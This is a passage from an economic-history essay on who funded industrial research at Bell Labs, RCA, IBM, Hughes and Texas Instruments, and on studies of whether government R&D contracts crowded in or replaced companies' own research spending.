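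The military and AT&T therefore both paid for the transistor, but for different parts of the work. Military money was important to the materials research before 1945 and to manufacturing after 1949, while AT&T paid the inventors in the years between.

### Missiles and missile defense

Most of the military money at Bell Labs paid for large engineering projects, which were quite different from the work of Shockley's group. In each project the laboratory designed a whole system, and other companies often built parts of it.

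These projects grew out of wartime work. Bell Labs had adapted the British magnetron, a powerful source of radar waves, for mass production, and had built electrical devices that calculated where to point an antiaircraft gun. Harmon (2002), a retired Bell Labs engineer writing from memory, traces the Nike missiles back to this work. The Army already had an optical device for aiming its 90 mm guns, and it asked Bell Labs for one that used radar. A guided missile posed a similar problem, except that the system had to keep steering the missile after launch.

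The Army and the Air Force asked Bell Labs to find out whether a ground-based guided missile was practical. Bell Labs' work with Douglas Aircraft led to Nike Ajax, which in 1954 became the world's first guided surface-to-air missile to enter service. The Army placed the missiles outside major American cities to shoot down Soviet bombers.

Kelly regarded Nike as a model of how research should fit into a military project. In his account, quoted in *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975), an initial study found that engineers already knew enough to build the system, except in one area of radar. Bell Labs researched that problem and did not begin the main project until it had an answer. Kelly thought other large military projects lost time because they mixed research with development in the hope of going faster.

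In the Nike example, military contracts paid for research with a defined purpose. The study of the missile system had identified the gap, the researchers had to close it, and an important project was waiting for the result. Kelly described his ordinary research as "non-scheduled", meaning that no one had to promise a result by a certain date. The Nike research may have been excellent, but it did not give scientists the freedom that Kelly had given Shockley's group in 1938.

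In March 1955 an Army colonel asked Bell Labs for an 18-month study of defenses against future air threats, including intercontinental ballistic missiles, which the United States was starting to develop. The work that followed lasted twenty years, according to Bell Labs' *ABM Research and Development at Bell Laboratories* (1975). It led to an operating missile defense system at Grand Forks, North Dakota, although AT&T had wanted to leave the field in 1970.

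The design changed repeatedly as the threat changed and the government revised its aims. SRMSC's *ABM R & D at Bell Labs*, an online copy of the same history, lists Nike-Zeus, Nike-X, Sentinel and Safeguard as the four main systems. The work covered radars that could track many objects, two types of interceptor missile, computers and software, and ways to protect equipment from nuclear explosions. Bell Labs also studied how objects behave as they re-enter the atmosphere, because a defense would have to tell a real warhead from a decoy.

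Some of this was real research, such as the work on recognizing warheads, and it would have been of little use to a telephone company. To that extent the contracts freed the laboratory from commercial motives, but only because a different customer, the military, had chosen the subject.

The 1956 settlement confined AT&T's commercial business to telecommunications and kept Bell Labs out of the general computer market, but it did not stop the company from working for the government. Under military contracts, Bell Labs could therefore go on designing advanced data-processing systems for missile defense that it could not have developed for commercial customers.

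### Listening for submarines

Bell Labs had studied sound and hearing since it was founded, because telephones carry speech. The Navy could use the same expertise to detect submarines. In 1950 the two began a top-secret program, Project Jezebel, which used underwater microphones to pick up the low-frequency sounds of distant vessels.

The first site was the island of Eleuthera in the Bahamas. Joseph Schott, from the acoustics department at Murray Hill, went there in 1951 to set up the microphones. AT&T's technical staff also worked on the island, tracking Soviet submarines.

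The Navy was buying skills that telephone revenue had helped to build over 25 years, so it did not have to create an acoustics laboratory first. A sponsor that pays only for the project at hand can get a great deal for its money, as long as someone else keeps paying for the laboratory between projects.

Bell Labs partly separated its military work from its other work. Most classified work took place at Whippany, New Jersey, about ten miles from Murray Hill. Noll writes that some was also done at Murray Hill and elsewhere, and that he did some classified research himself. A security department handled clearances, and employees wore badges color-coded by level of access.

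### Sandia

Bell Labs' closest involvement with the government was at Sandia, in New Mexico. Sandia had begun as a division of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, doing engineering work on the weapons. In 1949 the government wanted a new organization to manage it, and President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, asking the company to take over.

AT&T agreed, and Western Electric set up a subsidiary, the Sandia Corporation, to run the laboratory. Bell Labs helped manage it, and Kelly was a director of the subsidiary from 1952 to 1958. The government owned the laboratory and paid its costs. Western Electric charged no fee and made no profit. AT&T kept the arrangement until 1993.

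Under these terms Sandia earned no fee to pay for research at Bell Labs, and it took up the time of senior managers who could have been working on telephone projects.

AT&T may have gained in other ways. Morven suggests that during the Second World War the company's defense work helped it answer critics of its monopoly by showing that the country depended on AT&T. The same reasoning would apply in 1949, when the Justice Department filed its antitrust suit. Charging no fee also made it harder to accuse the company of profiting from nuclear weapons. These motives are plausible, but Truman had appealed to the national interest, and executives who had spent the war on military projects may simply have agreed with him.

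At Sandia, the government hired a company for its ability to manage research. The money supported a public laboratory, and little of it could have reached the scientists at Murray Hill. Adding Sandia's budget to Bell Labs' own would make the military share look much larger and misrepresent who paid for the basic research.

### Who paid for the basic research?

Telephone customers paid for most of the basic research at Bell Labs. Each local telephone company paid AT&T a small percentage of its revenue. About half of this money went to Bell Labs for research and development, and the rest covered AT&T's general functions. In 1975 AT&T paid for all of the laboratory's research and its "fundamental development", the stage at which engineers learn enough about a new device to begin designing products. Western Electric paid for the development of specific products.

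The executives who explained this to Physics Today wanted to show that research depended on keeping the Bell System together, because the government was suing to break it up. William Baker, the president of Bell Labs, had told a Senate subcommittee that a breakup would destroy the laboratory. But the budget figures fit the executives' description. If research still took 12% of the budget in 1975, as Noll estimates it did in the 1960s, it cost about $79 million that year. The government contributed $49.5 million in total, and much of that must have gone to development.

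AT&T's own 34% share of the budget overstates basic research because it also includes fundamental development. Noll's 12% is closer, but it too counts some work in the advanced development departments. Only about 6% of the staff belonged to the formal research area. In the mid-1960s, basic research cost around 0.3% of the Bell System's total revenue, which a monopoly with millions of customers could collect without anyone noticing it on the bill.

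This income was also steadier than military or commercial sales. Pierce, who spent much of his career at Bell Labs, thought the laboratory benefited from supporting a service, while manufacturers faced changing markets. He said defense work was the exception to this stability. According to Invention & Technology, Bell Labs could begin work on lasers and optical communication in the 1950s and wait until the 1980s for national fiber-optic networks because it expected AT&T to still be running the telephone system.

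Scientists funded by telephone revenue were not completely free to choose their research. In 1932 Karl Jansky discovered radio waves from space while looking for the source of static on transatlantic calls, and management refused to let him pursue the subject. By 1975 the laboratory supported some astrophysics but still ruled out experiments in high-energy physics. Funding was not automatic either. Kelly twice offered AT&T his resignation because he thought important work was short of funds, and both times he got what he wanted.

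Military contracts may have helped basic research in ways the accounts do not show. Overhead charged to the contracts may have covered part of the cost of libraries, computers and other shared facilities that AT&T would otherwise have paid for. Military work also gave the laboratory experience with radar and new materials. These benefits were probably substantial during the war and in the early 1950s. By 1975, when government work was 7.5% of income, they can't have been very large.

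The breakup of the Bell System in 1984 gives some idea of which source mattered more. In a study for the National Science Foundation, Noll found that total R&D funding and staff had held up well in the first few years. But AT&T now had to compete for customers, and in 1990 it reorganized Bell Labs to serve the business's near-term needs. Robert Dynes, a superconductivity expert who left for the University of California, said that good research had once been enough, but the important test was now its relevance to the company.

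## What did they pay for at RCA, IBM and other industrial laboratories?

Other companies did not have AT&T's telephone revenue, so public contracts could matter more to their research. Federal contracts paid for more than half of all R&D at IBM in the 1950s, though most of this money, as at Bell Labs, seems to have gone to engineering and production. RCA helped the Army develop a method of building electronics that soon became obsolete, and later took defense money as its own research funds ran short. The government seems to have mattered more to Hughes and Texas Instruments as a customer than as a sponsor of their inventors.

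Mowery cites the economist Kenneth Flamm's estimate that federal funds paid for 59% of computer-related R&D between 1949 and 1959 at seven companies: IBM, RCA, AT&T, General Electric, Raytheon, Sperry Rand and Computer Control Corporation. The public share could be much lower in other fields. At Bell Labs, the Department of Defense supported about 25% of transistor research in the 1950s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

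### RCA after the war

In 1941 RCA decided to bring its research together on a 260-acre site near Princeton, New Jersey. The laboratory opened the next year with 125 engineers and scientists. Burgess (2008) writes in *RCA Transistor History* that military contracts dominated its early work and did not necessarily relate to anything RCA manufactured. The staff worked on radar antennas, infrared cameras, navigation and fuses for antisubmarine weapons, as well as on television.

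These contracts kept the laboratory busy, but RCA had no part in the wartime program on semiconductor diodes for radar, which gave Bell Labs, General Electric and Westinghouse a head start. When Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948, Jerome Kurshan of RCA reproduced the effect in a day by cutting open a germanium diode and adding a second contact. Making a product took much longer because RCA had no experience in producing pure germanium. It got samples from Purdue University, where the Army was paying for semiconductor research, and so benefited from a public contract it did not hold. Full commercial production began only in May 1953.

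After the war, RCA's head, David Sarnoff, wanted research that would lead to new products. The laboratory expanded and turned to color television, audio equipment, computers and electronic components. By the end of 1947 it had eight sections, one of which handled contract projects. This suggests that RCA kept sponsored work apart from the rest, though it does not show how much of the budget came from contracts.

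RCA paid for its own research from sales and from licensing its radio and television patents to other manufacturers. Color television was the best-known result. Henry Kressel, who spent more than twenty years at RCA and rose to lead its research on electronic devices, writes in American Affairs' *Edison's Legacy* that the laboratory had invented all the core technologies by 1950, and that it succeeded because RCA had capital, a wide range of technical skills and its own broadcasting network, NBC. The armed services had little reason to order such a system, while RCA could expect to sell millions of television sets.

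### The micromodule

In the late 1950s the Army Signal Corps urgently wanted smaller and lighter equipment, from portable radios to satellite instruments. Its micromodule program ran from 1957 to 1963, with RCA as the main contractor. Engineers mounted transistors and other tiny components on ceramic plates, connected them and packed them into dense blocks. These blocks were a type of hybrid circuit, which combines separately manufactured parts.

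Radio & TV News (1958) reported that RCA had received a $5 million development contract and called it an "industrial preparedness measure". The phrase suggests that the Army was paying for an industry that could produce micromodules in quantity, as it had done for transistors when it funded pilot lines a few years earlier.

But in 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit, which puts many components on a single chip. This removed much of the need to pack separate parts together. Integrated circuits went on sale in 1961, two years before the micromodule program ended.

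Mowery and the economist Richard Nelson, quoted in Ran's student thesis *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises in the Development of U.S. Electronics Sector* (2007), regarded the Army's program at RCA and an Air Force miniaturization program at Westinghouse as failures. They thought the programs may have helped put both companies behind in integrated circuits. Engineers working on a military design had less time for products the company could sell elsewhere.

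This is plausible but hard to prove, because RCA was studying other microcircuits at the same time. *Industrial Research in Microcircuitry at RCA* (2012) describes the company's work on several new kinds of transistor between 1953 and 1963. That research led RCA to pioneer the production of CMOS chips, a low-power type of integrated circuit, in the late 1960s and 1970s. The micromodule contract evidently did not stop RCA from exploring alternatives, though it may have slowed that work.

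According to the Computer History Museum's *1964*, IBM mass-produced hybrid circuits for its System/360 computers, and other manufacturers used them in precision instruments and car controls. IBM may have taken nothing from RCA's program, but its use of hybrid circuits makes the Army's choice look less foolish.

The Army probably committed itself to one method for too long. If it had specified only the size, weight and reliability of the equipment, its contractors could have switched to integrated circuits as soon as they worked better.

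### Defense money as a replacement for company money

RCA's later contracts led to more useful technology. American Affairs' *The Digital Age Produces Binary Outcomes*, an essay calling for more defense research, gives two examples. RCA made the first CMOS chips in 1968 under a contract from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), to process weather data in the cockpits of military aircraft. Ten years later such chips ran the radar of the F-15 fighter, and they eventually became the standard in civilian computers. In the 1970s the Department of Defense also paid RCA to develop ways to light battlefields at night. This work involved semiconductor lasers, which became the light source for fiber-optic networks.

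In both cases, however, important research came before the contract. The CMOS chips followed a decade of work on microcircuits at RCA, and Fairchild Semiconductor had invented the CMOS method in 1963. Kressel had chosen to study semiconductor lasers as a new researcher at RCA, when most people considered them useless. He learned why they worked so badly and helped to invent a better structure. RCA was selling the improved laser by 1969, two years after he began. The contracts probably mattered most at the next stage, when a device worked but few civilian customers wanted it yet.

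By the late 1970s Japanese competition was reducing the profits of American electronics companies, and their managers cut long-term research first. Kressel recalls that the Department of Defense then increased its support for electronics research at the central laboratories. This is close to the best case for a public sponsor, since company money was falling for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

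Kressel writes that income from government contracts was not enough to save the laboratories, and that they gradually became engineering contractors for their companies' product divisions, which set specific objectives. General Electric bought RCA in the mid-1980s, and the Princeton laboratory passed to SRI International, a nonprofit research institute that depends heavily on government work.

Kressel is loyal to RCA. For example, he credits it with the first magnetic-core memory, which the National Research Council describes as MIT's invention. But he valued defense contracts and had used them in his own laser research, so his conclusion that they could not replace company funding deserves some weight.

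### How IBM came to build SAGE

Judging by these accounts, IBM received far more public money during its rise than RCA's laboratory did during its decline. The federal share of IBM's R&D was above half in the 1950s and still about 35% in 1963. The share fell sharply only in the late 1960s, while the dollar amount of federal funding continued to grow.

The largest project was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air-defense system. Its computers combined reports from radar stations, displayed the positions of aircraft and helped officers send fighters against intruders.

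The essential research took place at MIT, before IBM had a contract. In 1944 the Navy wanted a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft. Jay Forrester, who led the computer work, decided the simulator needed a fast digital computer, and his project, Whirlwind, became an attempt to build a general-purpose machine that could respond to events as they happened. The estimated cost rose from $875,000 to almost $3 million by 1947. By 1949 Whirlwind was using nearly 65% of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics, and the Navy planned to cut its annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000. The Air Force rescued the project because it needed such a computer for air defense. In total, the Navy spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the Air Force $13.8 million.

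Whirlwind needed a better memory because storage tubes were expensive and unreliable. Forrester and a graduate student, Bill Papian, developed magnetic-core memory, which stores each bit in a small ring of magnetic material. They had a working prototype by late 1951. SAGE's designers at MIT also had some money for advanced research that they could spend without approval. One of them, Norman Taylor, later said they had used it to build a much larger memory without asking the steering committee.

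MIT then needed a company that could build several dozen reliable copies of an experimental machine. It considered RCA, Raytheon, Remington Rand, Sylvania and IBM, and chose IBM in October 1952. The Air Force gave IBM a prime contract for the detailed design in April 1953. These dates come from *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971* (Mancke, Fisher and McKie, 1980), a history that IBM submitted in its defense at an antitrust trial.

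IBM's head, Thomas Watson Jr., wanted the production contract more than the design work. History of Computer Communications quotes him recalling that he worked harder for it than for any other sale, because he knew the government's money would finance mass production of computers at IBM. He agreed to risk IBM's own money on a factory with only a handshake from Forrester and no legal guarantee. He was relying on what economists call guaranteed demand, the expectation that a firm that does well on an R&D contract will receive the production contract without competition.

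### What IBM earned and learned

IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned over $500 million, or about $9 million each. At the peak, between 7,000 and 8,000 of its employees worked on the project. The first SAGE center opened in 1958 and the last in 1963. By then the main threat was long-range Soviet missiles rather than the bombers SAGE was built to track, but IBM's gains did not depend on whether the system was still useful to the Air Force.

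Core memory is the clearest example of what the contracts paid for. IBM announced two commercial computers that used it, the 704 and 705, in 1954, before it finished the SAGE prototype in the summer of 1955. According to the Computer History Museum's *SAGE Core Memory Array*, the design came from MIT, but IBM learned how to manufacture it. Core memory soon replaced every other type and remained dominant until 1973. MIT also licensed the technology to RCA, General Electric, Univac and others. It earned $25 million in royalties from nongovernment sales, more than the Navy and the Air Force had spent on Whirlwind.

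IBM also learned from SAGE how to run a large system in which many people in distant places used the same computer data. It drew on this experience when it developed the SABRE reservation system with American Airlines, which sold seats from many offices much as the Air Force watched the sky from many radar stations.

IBM learned less about programming from SAGE than one might expect, because it did not write most of the software. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, took on the programming and in 1956 turned its programming division into a separate nonprofit company. By 1963 this company had trained more than 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them had left for other employers. It did not match outside offers, partly because Air Force pay scales limited what it could offer. The Air Force thus paid to train programmers for the whole industry, including IBM's competitors.

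IBM's own history goes further and lists the Fortran programming language and the System/360 among the products that built on SAGE. The connection with Fortran is fairly weak. IBM developed the language for the 704, which had core memory, but scientists and engineers would have wanted an easier way to write programs even without SAGE.

Public money alone may not explain IBM's success. Remington Rand also had government customers, and it had the first commercial electronic computer, the Univac, yet it fell behind. Mancke, Fisher and McKie emphasize the help that IBM gave its customers. In 1954 John Mauchly, one of the Univac's designers, complained that Remington Rand sent out fewer people than IBM to help customers with their programs. IBM's lawyers had a reason to prefer this explanation to one based on government support, but Mowery too thinks that IBM's long experience with office machines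 was important. IBM already knew how to sell machines to businesses when SAGE paid it to learn how to build computers.

Ordinary government purchases also helped by reducing the initial risk of building new computers. In the early 1950s IBM built its first large electronic computer, the 701, partly because the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had assured it that each would buy at least one. When IBM considered the smaller 650, it expected to sell 250 machines, 50 of them to the government, and those government sales influenced its decision to go ahead. It eventually sold 1,800, because private customers bought far more than it had planned for.

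### Stretch and the fastest computers

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission gave IBM a contract for a much faster computer for Los Alamos. IBM installed this machine, called Stretch, in 1961 and built seven more. About half of them went to nuclear weapons research and design. The National Security Agency had also paid IBM to improve its core memories and its designs for very fast computers.

The weapons laboratories wanted faster computers than most businesses could use. When Livermore invited bids for a high-speed computer in 1955, its requirements forced the competing companies to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes. The laboratory could therefore advance computer design just by specifying what it would buy. Stretch had a market of only eight machines, compared with 1,800 for the IBM 650, so IBM's commercial benefit from Stretch must have come mainly from what its engineers learned.

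Government influence lasted longest in the market for the most powerful computers. By 1966 federal installations made up no more than 10% of all computers in the United States, but in 1972 the government still bought more than 40% of the most powerful class. Its share of that class did not fall to about 13% until 1980.

IBM opened a large research center, named after Watson's father, in 1961. The director, Emanuel Piore, had come from the Office of Naval Research and emphasized basic research. The National Research Council explains that IBM could now afford such a laboratory because it had become so large. Public contracts had helped build the business, but its commercial income made this research possible, much as telephone revenue did at Bell Labs.

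### The laser at Hughes

Several military agencies sponsored the race to build the first laser. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) lists the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the Army Signal Corps and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). ARPA funded TRG, a small New York company. Hughes Research Laboratories demonstrated the first working laser, made from a ruby crystal, on May 16, 1960.

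Hughes was a military contractor, but it seems to have paid for the first laser, a ruby laser, from its own research funds. The government may still have borne part of the cost, if Hughes charged the work to its contracts as IR&D. The armed services were also paying other teams to build a laser, so Hughes and every other laboratory in the field could see that there would be a buyer.

Nearly ten years later, the Department of Defense still made up 63.4% of the laser market. Civilian uses developed slowly. Bell Labs did not demonstrate fiber-optic communication until 1976, and supermarket scanners and optical discs became common only in the 1980s. In the 1960s, government support for lasers used in measurement and communication let company laboratories improve the technology and produce it on a larger scale. When military purchases grew more slowly in the early 1970s and universities bought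 fewer lasers, companies turned to civilian products that promised a quick return.

Belenzon and Cioaca have little doubt that early military demand made the commercial laser industry possible. Military buyers certainly paid for improvements when few other customers would. But telephone companies also had a strong reason to develop lasers, which could replace much of their existing network. Without the military, lasers would probably have reached civilian customers later, and perhaps from fewer companies, but it is hard to believe they would never have arrived.

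### Texas Instruments and the first market for chips

Texas Instruments paid for most of Kilby's work itself and had good reason to expect military orders. In 1954 it had introduced the first commercially successful silicon transistor, which the armed services quickly adopted for radar and missiles. The company wanted Kilby to find something that would expand the military market and, in time, the commercial one.

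Mowery compares the prospect of these orders to a prize, which puts the risk on the company. If Kilby had failed, Texas Instruments, not the government, would have lost money. Texas Instruments was also free to choose the method, while RCA was working on the Army's micromodules. But a company will only compete for such a prize if the government might buy the result.

Two early customers for integrated circuits were particularly important. In 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract to design 22 special circuits for the Minuteman II missile's guidance system, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. The guidance computer for the Apollo spacecraft, a civilian NASA project, was the largest user of integrated circuits through 1965. Each computer needed about 4,000, and the program used 200,000, at $20 to $30 apiece.

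Mowery gives the size of the American market for integrated circuits and the government's share of it. Multiplying the two gives the last column below.

| Year | Total sales, millions of dollars | Government share | Government purchases, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| 1965 | 79 | 55% | 43 |
| 1969 | 413 | 36% | 149 |
| 1974 | 1,204 | 20% | 241 |
| 1978 | 2,080 | 10% | 208 |

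The government's share of chip purchases fell from 100% to 10% in 16 years, although its own purchases grew about fiftyfold, because private customers, above all computer makers, bought much more. Military orders had helped private demand grow by making chips cheaper. A company's cost per chip fell by 20% to 30% each time its cumulative output doubled, so three doublings would cut the cost by about half to two-thirds. The first buyers paid for this learning, and few private customers would have done so at the original prices. Brock's *An Existential Entrepreneur* describes the military of this period as a growing customer that did not much mind the price.

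The armed services also required a chip supplier to find a second American company that could make an identical chip, so that a weapon would not depend on one factory. Suppliers had to share their designs and enough of their production methods for the second company to copy the chip. This purchasing rule helped spread the results of research that the government had not funded, much as a clause in an R&D contract had let the government circulate results from Bell Labs.

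People at the time disagreed about who deserved credit for integrated circuits. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age* attributes the technology's birth and growth largely to wise policy at the Department of Defense. Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild's semiconductor division, accepts in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that the military had a large effect, but says that much more of the new technology came from company-sponsored research than from direct military funding. Noyce had his own reasons to stress what companies had paid, but his account fits what happened at Texas Instruments better.

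Once private customers dominated the market, the government could no longer steer it. By the 1970s chips made to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones, although they could withstand more heat and vibration. In 1980 the Department of Defense began a program to develop faster military chips, planning to spend a little over $200 million in six years. The program lasted ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. Mowery takes this as a sign of how little influence the government had left.

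### Who got the research contracts, and who made the sales?

Figures collected by the economist John Tilton for the semiconductor industry show that the government behaved very differently as a sponsor and as a buyer. In 1959 new firms such as Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Transitron received 22% of federal R&D contracts but made 63% of the industry's sales. Western Electric and eight established makers of vacuum tubes received the other 78% of the R&D money and made 37% of the sales. For each dollar of sales, the established firms received about six times as much federal R&D money as the new firms.

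Part of this gap is reasonable, because the established firms did more research for their size and accounted for about half of the industry's privately funded R&D. But even relative to that spending, they received about three and a half times as much federal R&D money as the new firms.

The military did not favor established firms when it bought semiconductors. New firms made 69% of sales to the military, slightly more than their share of the whole market. An official can test transistors, but has to judge a company seeking a research contract by its staff and reputation, which favors large laboratories.

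Ran quotes Mowery and Nelson's view that government purchases did more for the industry than R&D contracts, since private money had paid for all the major advances in transistors. The figures only partly support this. Most of the new semiconductor firms were founded by people from established electronics companies. Some of what these founders knew may have come from government-funded research at their old employers, in which case part of the benefit of the 78% would appear in the new firms' sales.

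### Where the cases differ

The government usually paid these companies for something it intended to use. It could fund such work very generously, and sometimes supported a technology for years before private customers wanted it. Research without a definite use needed other funding. IBM and RCA paid for it mainly from their own income, while the money for core memory came through a university project that the Navy nearly stopped.

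A contract's value to the company's other business depended largely on whether civilian customers had similar needs. Airlines and banks could use much of what IBM had learned from SAGE. RCA's micromodules also met a need that civilian manufacturers shared, but a better solution appeared before the program ended.

Timing also mattered. IBM had its largest contracts while its computer business was young, and by the time the government's share of funding fell, commercial sales could support a research center. RCA's laboratory turned to defense money when the company's profits were already shrinking. The contracts kept some projects going, but the product divisions still took control of the rest.

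## Did public contracts add to companies' own research or replace it?

On average, R&D contracts seem to have led companies to spend more of their own money on research. Most estimates of the increase fall between about 25 and 85 cents for each public dollar. The type of contract made a large difference. Companies spent more when they were competing for work that could lead to big orders. In one study, they spent less when the government gave them research money without a competition.

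Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million of its own money on research and then wins a $10 million R&D contract. If its own spending rises to $105 million, the contract has crowded in $5 million. If it falls to $90 million, the contract has crowded out $10 million, and the public has paid for research that would have happened anyway.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Companies that win contracts differ from those that do not. *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca 2025) describes a sample of listed companies in which R&D contractors spent an average of $265 million a year on their own R&D, eight times as much as other companies. But these contractors also had more than six times the sales, so the contracts are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

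Following the same company over time helps, but it does not remove the problem. A promising new technology may attract both public contracts and company money, which makes the contracts look more effective than they are. The government may also give contracts to struggling suppliers to keep them in business, which makes the contracts look less effective than they are.

The estimated link between defense contracts and companies' own R&D can depend heavily on the comparison used. In *Reagan's Innovation Dividend?*, Draca (2013) finds that companies with 10% more defense contracts than others in their industry spend about 4% more on their own R&D. When he instead compares each company with itself over time and allows for industry trends, 10% more contracts are associated with only 0.7% more R&D spending.

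The better studies therefore use changes in public spending that the company did not cause. If the Pentagon buys more missiles because of a war, for example, missile makers win more contracts for reasons unrelated to their own research plans.

It is also hard to say what counts as a company's own money. Company accounts leave out research that a customer orders and pays for. According to Cioaca, they include IR&D, even though the government may repay part of it. Some of the apparent increase in company spending may therefore be public money, so the estimates may overstate crowding in.

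### Spending money to win a contract

Lichtenberg's *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts* (1986) argues that the government encourages companies to pay for military research because officials often do not know which company can best do a difficult project. Officials hold a design competition, and each company shows its ability by spending its own money on a technical proposal.

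He compares this to education in the job market. Employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability if able people find it easier to earn one. Similarly, a good proposal should cost a capable company less than it costs a weak company. If the government paid for all the proposals, it would learn much less from them about which companies could do the work.

These proposals were expensive to prepare and typically ran to between 23,000 and 38,000 pages. Lockheed reportedly spent about $75 million of its own money between 1964 and 1966 to improve its chances of winning contracts, and had more than 1,000 employees working on its proposal for the C-5A transport aircraft.

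Lichtenberg followed 187 large companies from 1979 to 1984. To isolate changes in government demand, he added up what the government spent each year on the kinds of products each company sold to it. He estimated that an extra dollar of government sales led a company to spend 9.8 cents more on R&D, compared with 2.3 cents for an extra dollar of private sales.

From these figures he concludes that about 30% of private industrial R&D in 1984 was related to government procurement, though the companies paid for this research themselves. He reached this figure by multiplying each kind of sale by its estimated effect on R&D, not by counting military projects. This gave $8.4 billion of R&D due to government sales and $20.9 billion due to private sales. The $8.4 billion is 29% of the combined estimate, but only 24% of the $34.4 billion that companies actually spent on R&D that year.

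His claim that federal demand caused almost half of the growth in private R&D from 1979 to 1984 needs the same correction. Federal demand caused almost half of the $9 billion increase that his model attributes to sales. Private R&D spending actually rose by $16.6 billion, so the government's share of the growth was closer to a quarter.

The 30% figure also covers every type of contract, including those for finished aircraft. The results look very different when Lichtenberg separates them:

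| Type of sale | Change in company R&D for each extra dollar |
|---|---|
| R&D contract, competitive | +48 cents |
| Other government contract, competitive | +15 cents |
| R&D contract, noncompetitive | −20 cents |
| Other government contract, noncompetitive | +8 cents |
| Sale to private customers | +2 cents |

These are his simpler estimates. When he corrects for a company's influence on its own government sales, he finds a similar pattern, but the figures are very imprecise. Belenzon and Cioaca report that in the version he published in 1988, which covered 169 companies, each dollar of competitive contracts added 54 cents of company R&D.

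The noncompetitive R&D contracts are the clearest case of crowding out in these studies, but even they replaced only part of companies' own spending. If a company cut its own spending by 20 cents for each public dollar, total research spending still rose by 80 cents.

Crowding in, where public contracts lead companies to spend more on their own research, does not always benefit the public. Several companies may pay for similar work to compete for a contract that only one can win. Lichtenberg also considers the possibility that, without some public reimbursement, companies would spend too little to show which of them is best. Official statistics counted this spending as civilian research, though he thought much of it was military.

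An older study by Levy and Terleckyj (1983) used national totals instead of company records. It found that each dollar of federal R&D contracts with industry led to 27 cents of private R&D, according to Knott's *Has Corporate Science Really Declined* (2025). National totals make it especially hard to tell whether public money caused the private spending or both followed the same opportunities.

### Guaranteed demand

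Guaranteed demand gives a company a reason to do research for less than it costs. In 2021 NASA awarded SpaceX a $2.9 billion contract to develop a lunar lander. Blue Origin, which had lost the bid, then offered to put up to $2 billion of its own money into the project to stay in the competition. Cioaca attributes the offer to the billions of dollars in later orders that the winner could expect. NASA did not respond, but in 2023 it gave Blue Origin a contract worth up to $3.4 billion for a second lander.

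*Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2025) models when the government should combine research and production contracts. In the model, two companies compete to design the best prototype, and the government cannot observe how hard they work on it. Several manufacturers can then make the finished product. The government can either auction production separately or promise to buy the product from the winner of the research competition.

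Suppose two manufacturers could make the product for $80 million and $100 million. In the model's auction, the lower-cost manufacturer wins and receives $100 million, the other's cost. The research winner could make the product for $90 million, but it would not normally bid, because preparing for production costs more than it could expect to earn.

If the government has promised to buy from the research winner, it becomes worthwhile for the winner to prepare for production. The winner can hold the auction itself and enter its own factory as a bidder. The manufacturer with costs of $80 million still gets the work, but receives only $90 million. The research winner saves $10 million, so the government can pay it $10 million less for the research without weakening its incentive to do good work.

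In this model, combining the contracts has no advantage if the research company cannot manufacture, or if production is so cheap to enter that the losing research company would bid anyway. The government should therefore gain most when the research is hard to monitor and the company can make the product.

Crowding in here means only that the company pays part of the research bill because it expects to earn the money back from production. The amount of research stays the same, so a finding that companies contributed their own money does not by itself show that the public got more research.

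### What the contract records show

To test the model, Belenzon and Cioaca matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to 4,520 listed American companies for the years 1980 to 2015. They looked for changes in R&D contracts that an individual company was unlikely to have caused, such as changes in contracts to the rest of its industry or in federal agencies' research budgets.

One of their measures uses the difference between the budget an agency requested and the budget Congress gave it. The request may reflect promising technology, but they assume the difference comes from political bargaining. This assumption is reasonable, though members of Congress can also respond to promising technology.

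They estimate that an extra $10 million in R&D contracts led a company to spend $5.3 million more of its own money on R&D. For the average company in the sample, this means that nearly doubling its R&D contracts would raise its own R&D spending by about 5%.

The same increase in contracts raised the number of scientific publications by about 3%, or one more paper for every $23 million in contracts. Companies also employed more scientists listed in a directory of renowned researchers. Cioaca puts this increase at 12%, but that looks too high. Using the averages, I calculate that the underlying estimate implies about 2%.

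The contracts did not significantly increase patents, and the estimate is slightly negative when the study weights patents by how often later patents cite them. Belenzon and Cioaca think the government has less need to promise future orders for development than for research, because officials can monitor development more easily. But a company with an assured buyer may have less reason to patent, or may prefer to keep its methods secret, so development may still have grown.

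Changing national priorities at the end of the Cold War sharply increased R&D contracts to some industries between 1991 and 1994, while those industries' total sales changed only moderately. Cioaca compares 111 companies in these industries that had held R&D contracts in the early 1980s with 1,284 that had not. The earlier contractors published more and employed more renowned scientists, but their total R&D spending did not change.

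This conflicts with the estimate of $5.3 million. Cioaca suggests that the companies may have moved money from development to research without changing their total R&D spending. If so, the contracts changed what the companies studied, which might satisfy a sponsor that cares about a neglected subject.

### Is the promise of orders really the cause?

The evidence for guaranteed demand is indirect because no R&D contract states that a production contract will follow and federal records do not link the two kinds of contract.

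R&D contracts increased publications at large companies, which are more likely to have factories, but not at small ones. The increase came with contracts from the Army, Navy and Air Force, which awarded roughly half of their production contracts without competition. Contracts from DARPA, which buys very little finished equipment, had no such effect.

The comparison between agencies is fairly persuasive, because DARPA also pays for advanced research but can rarely promise a large order. A comparison between industries is weaker. The estimated effect is almost three times as large in industries where noncompetitive production contracts are common, but both estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

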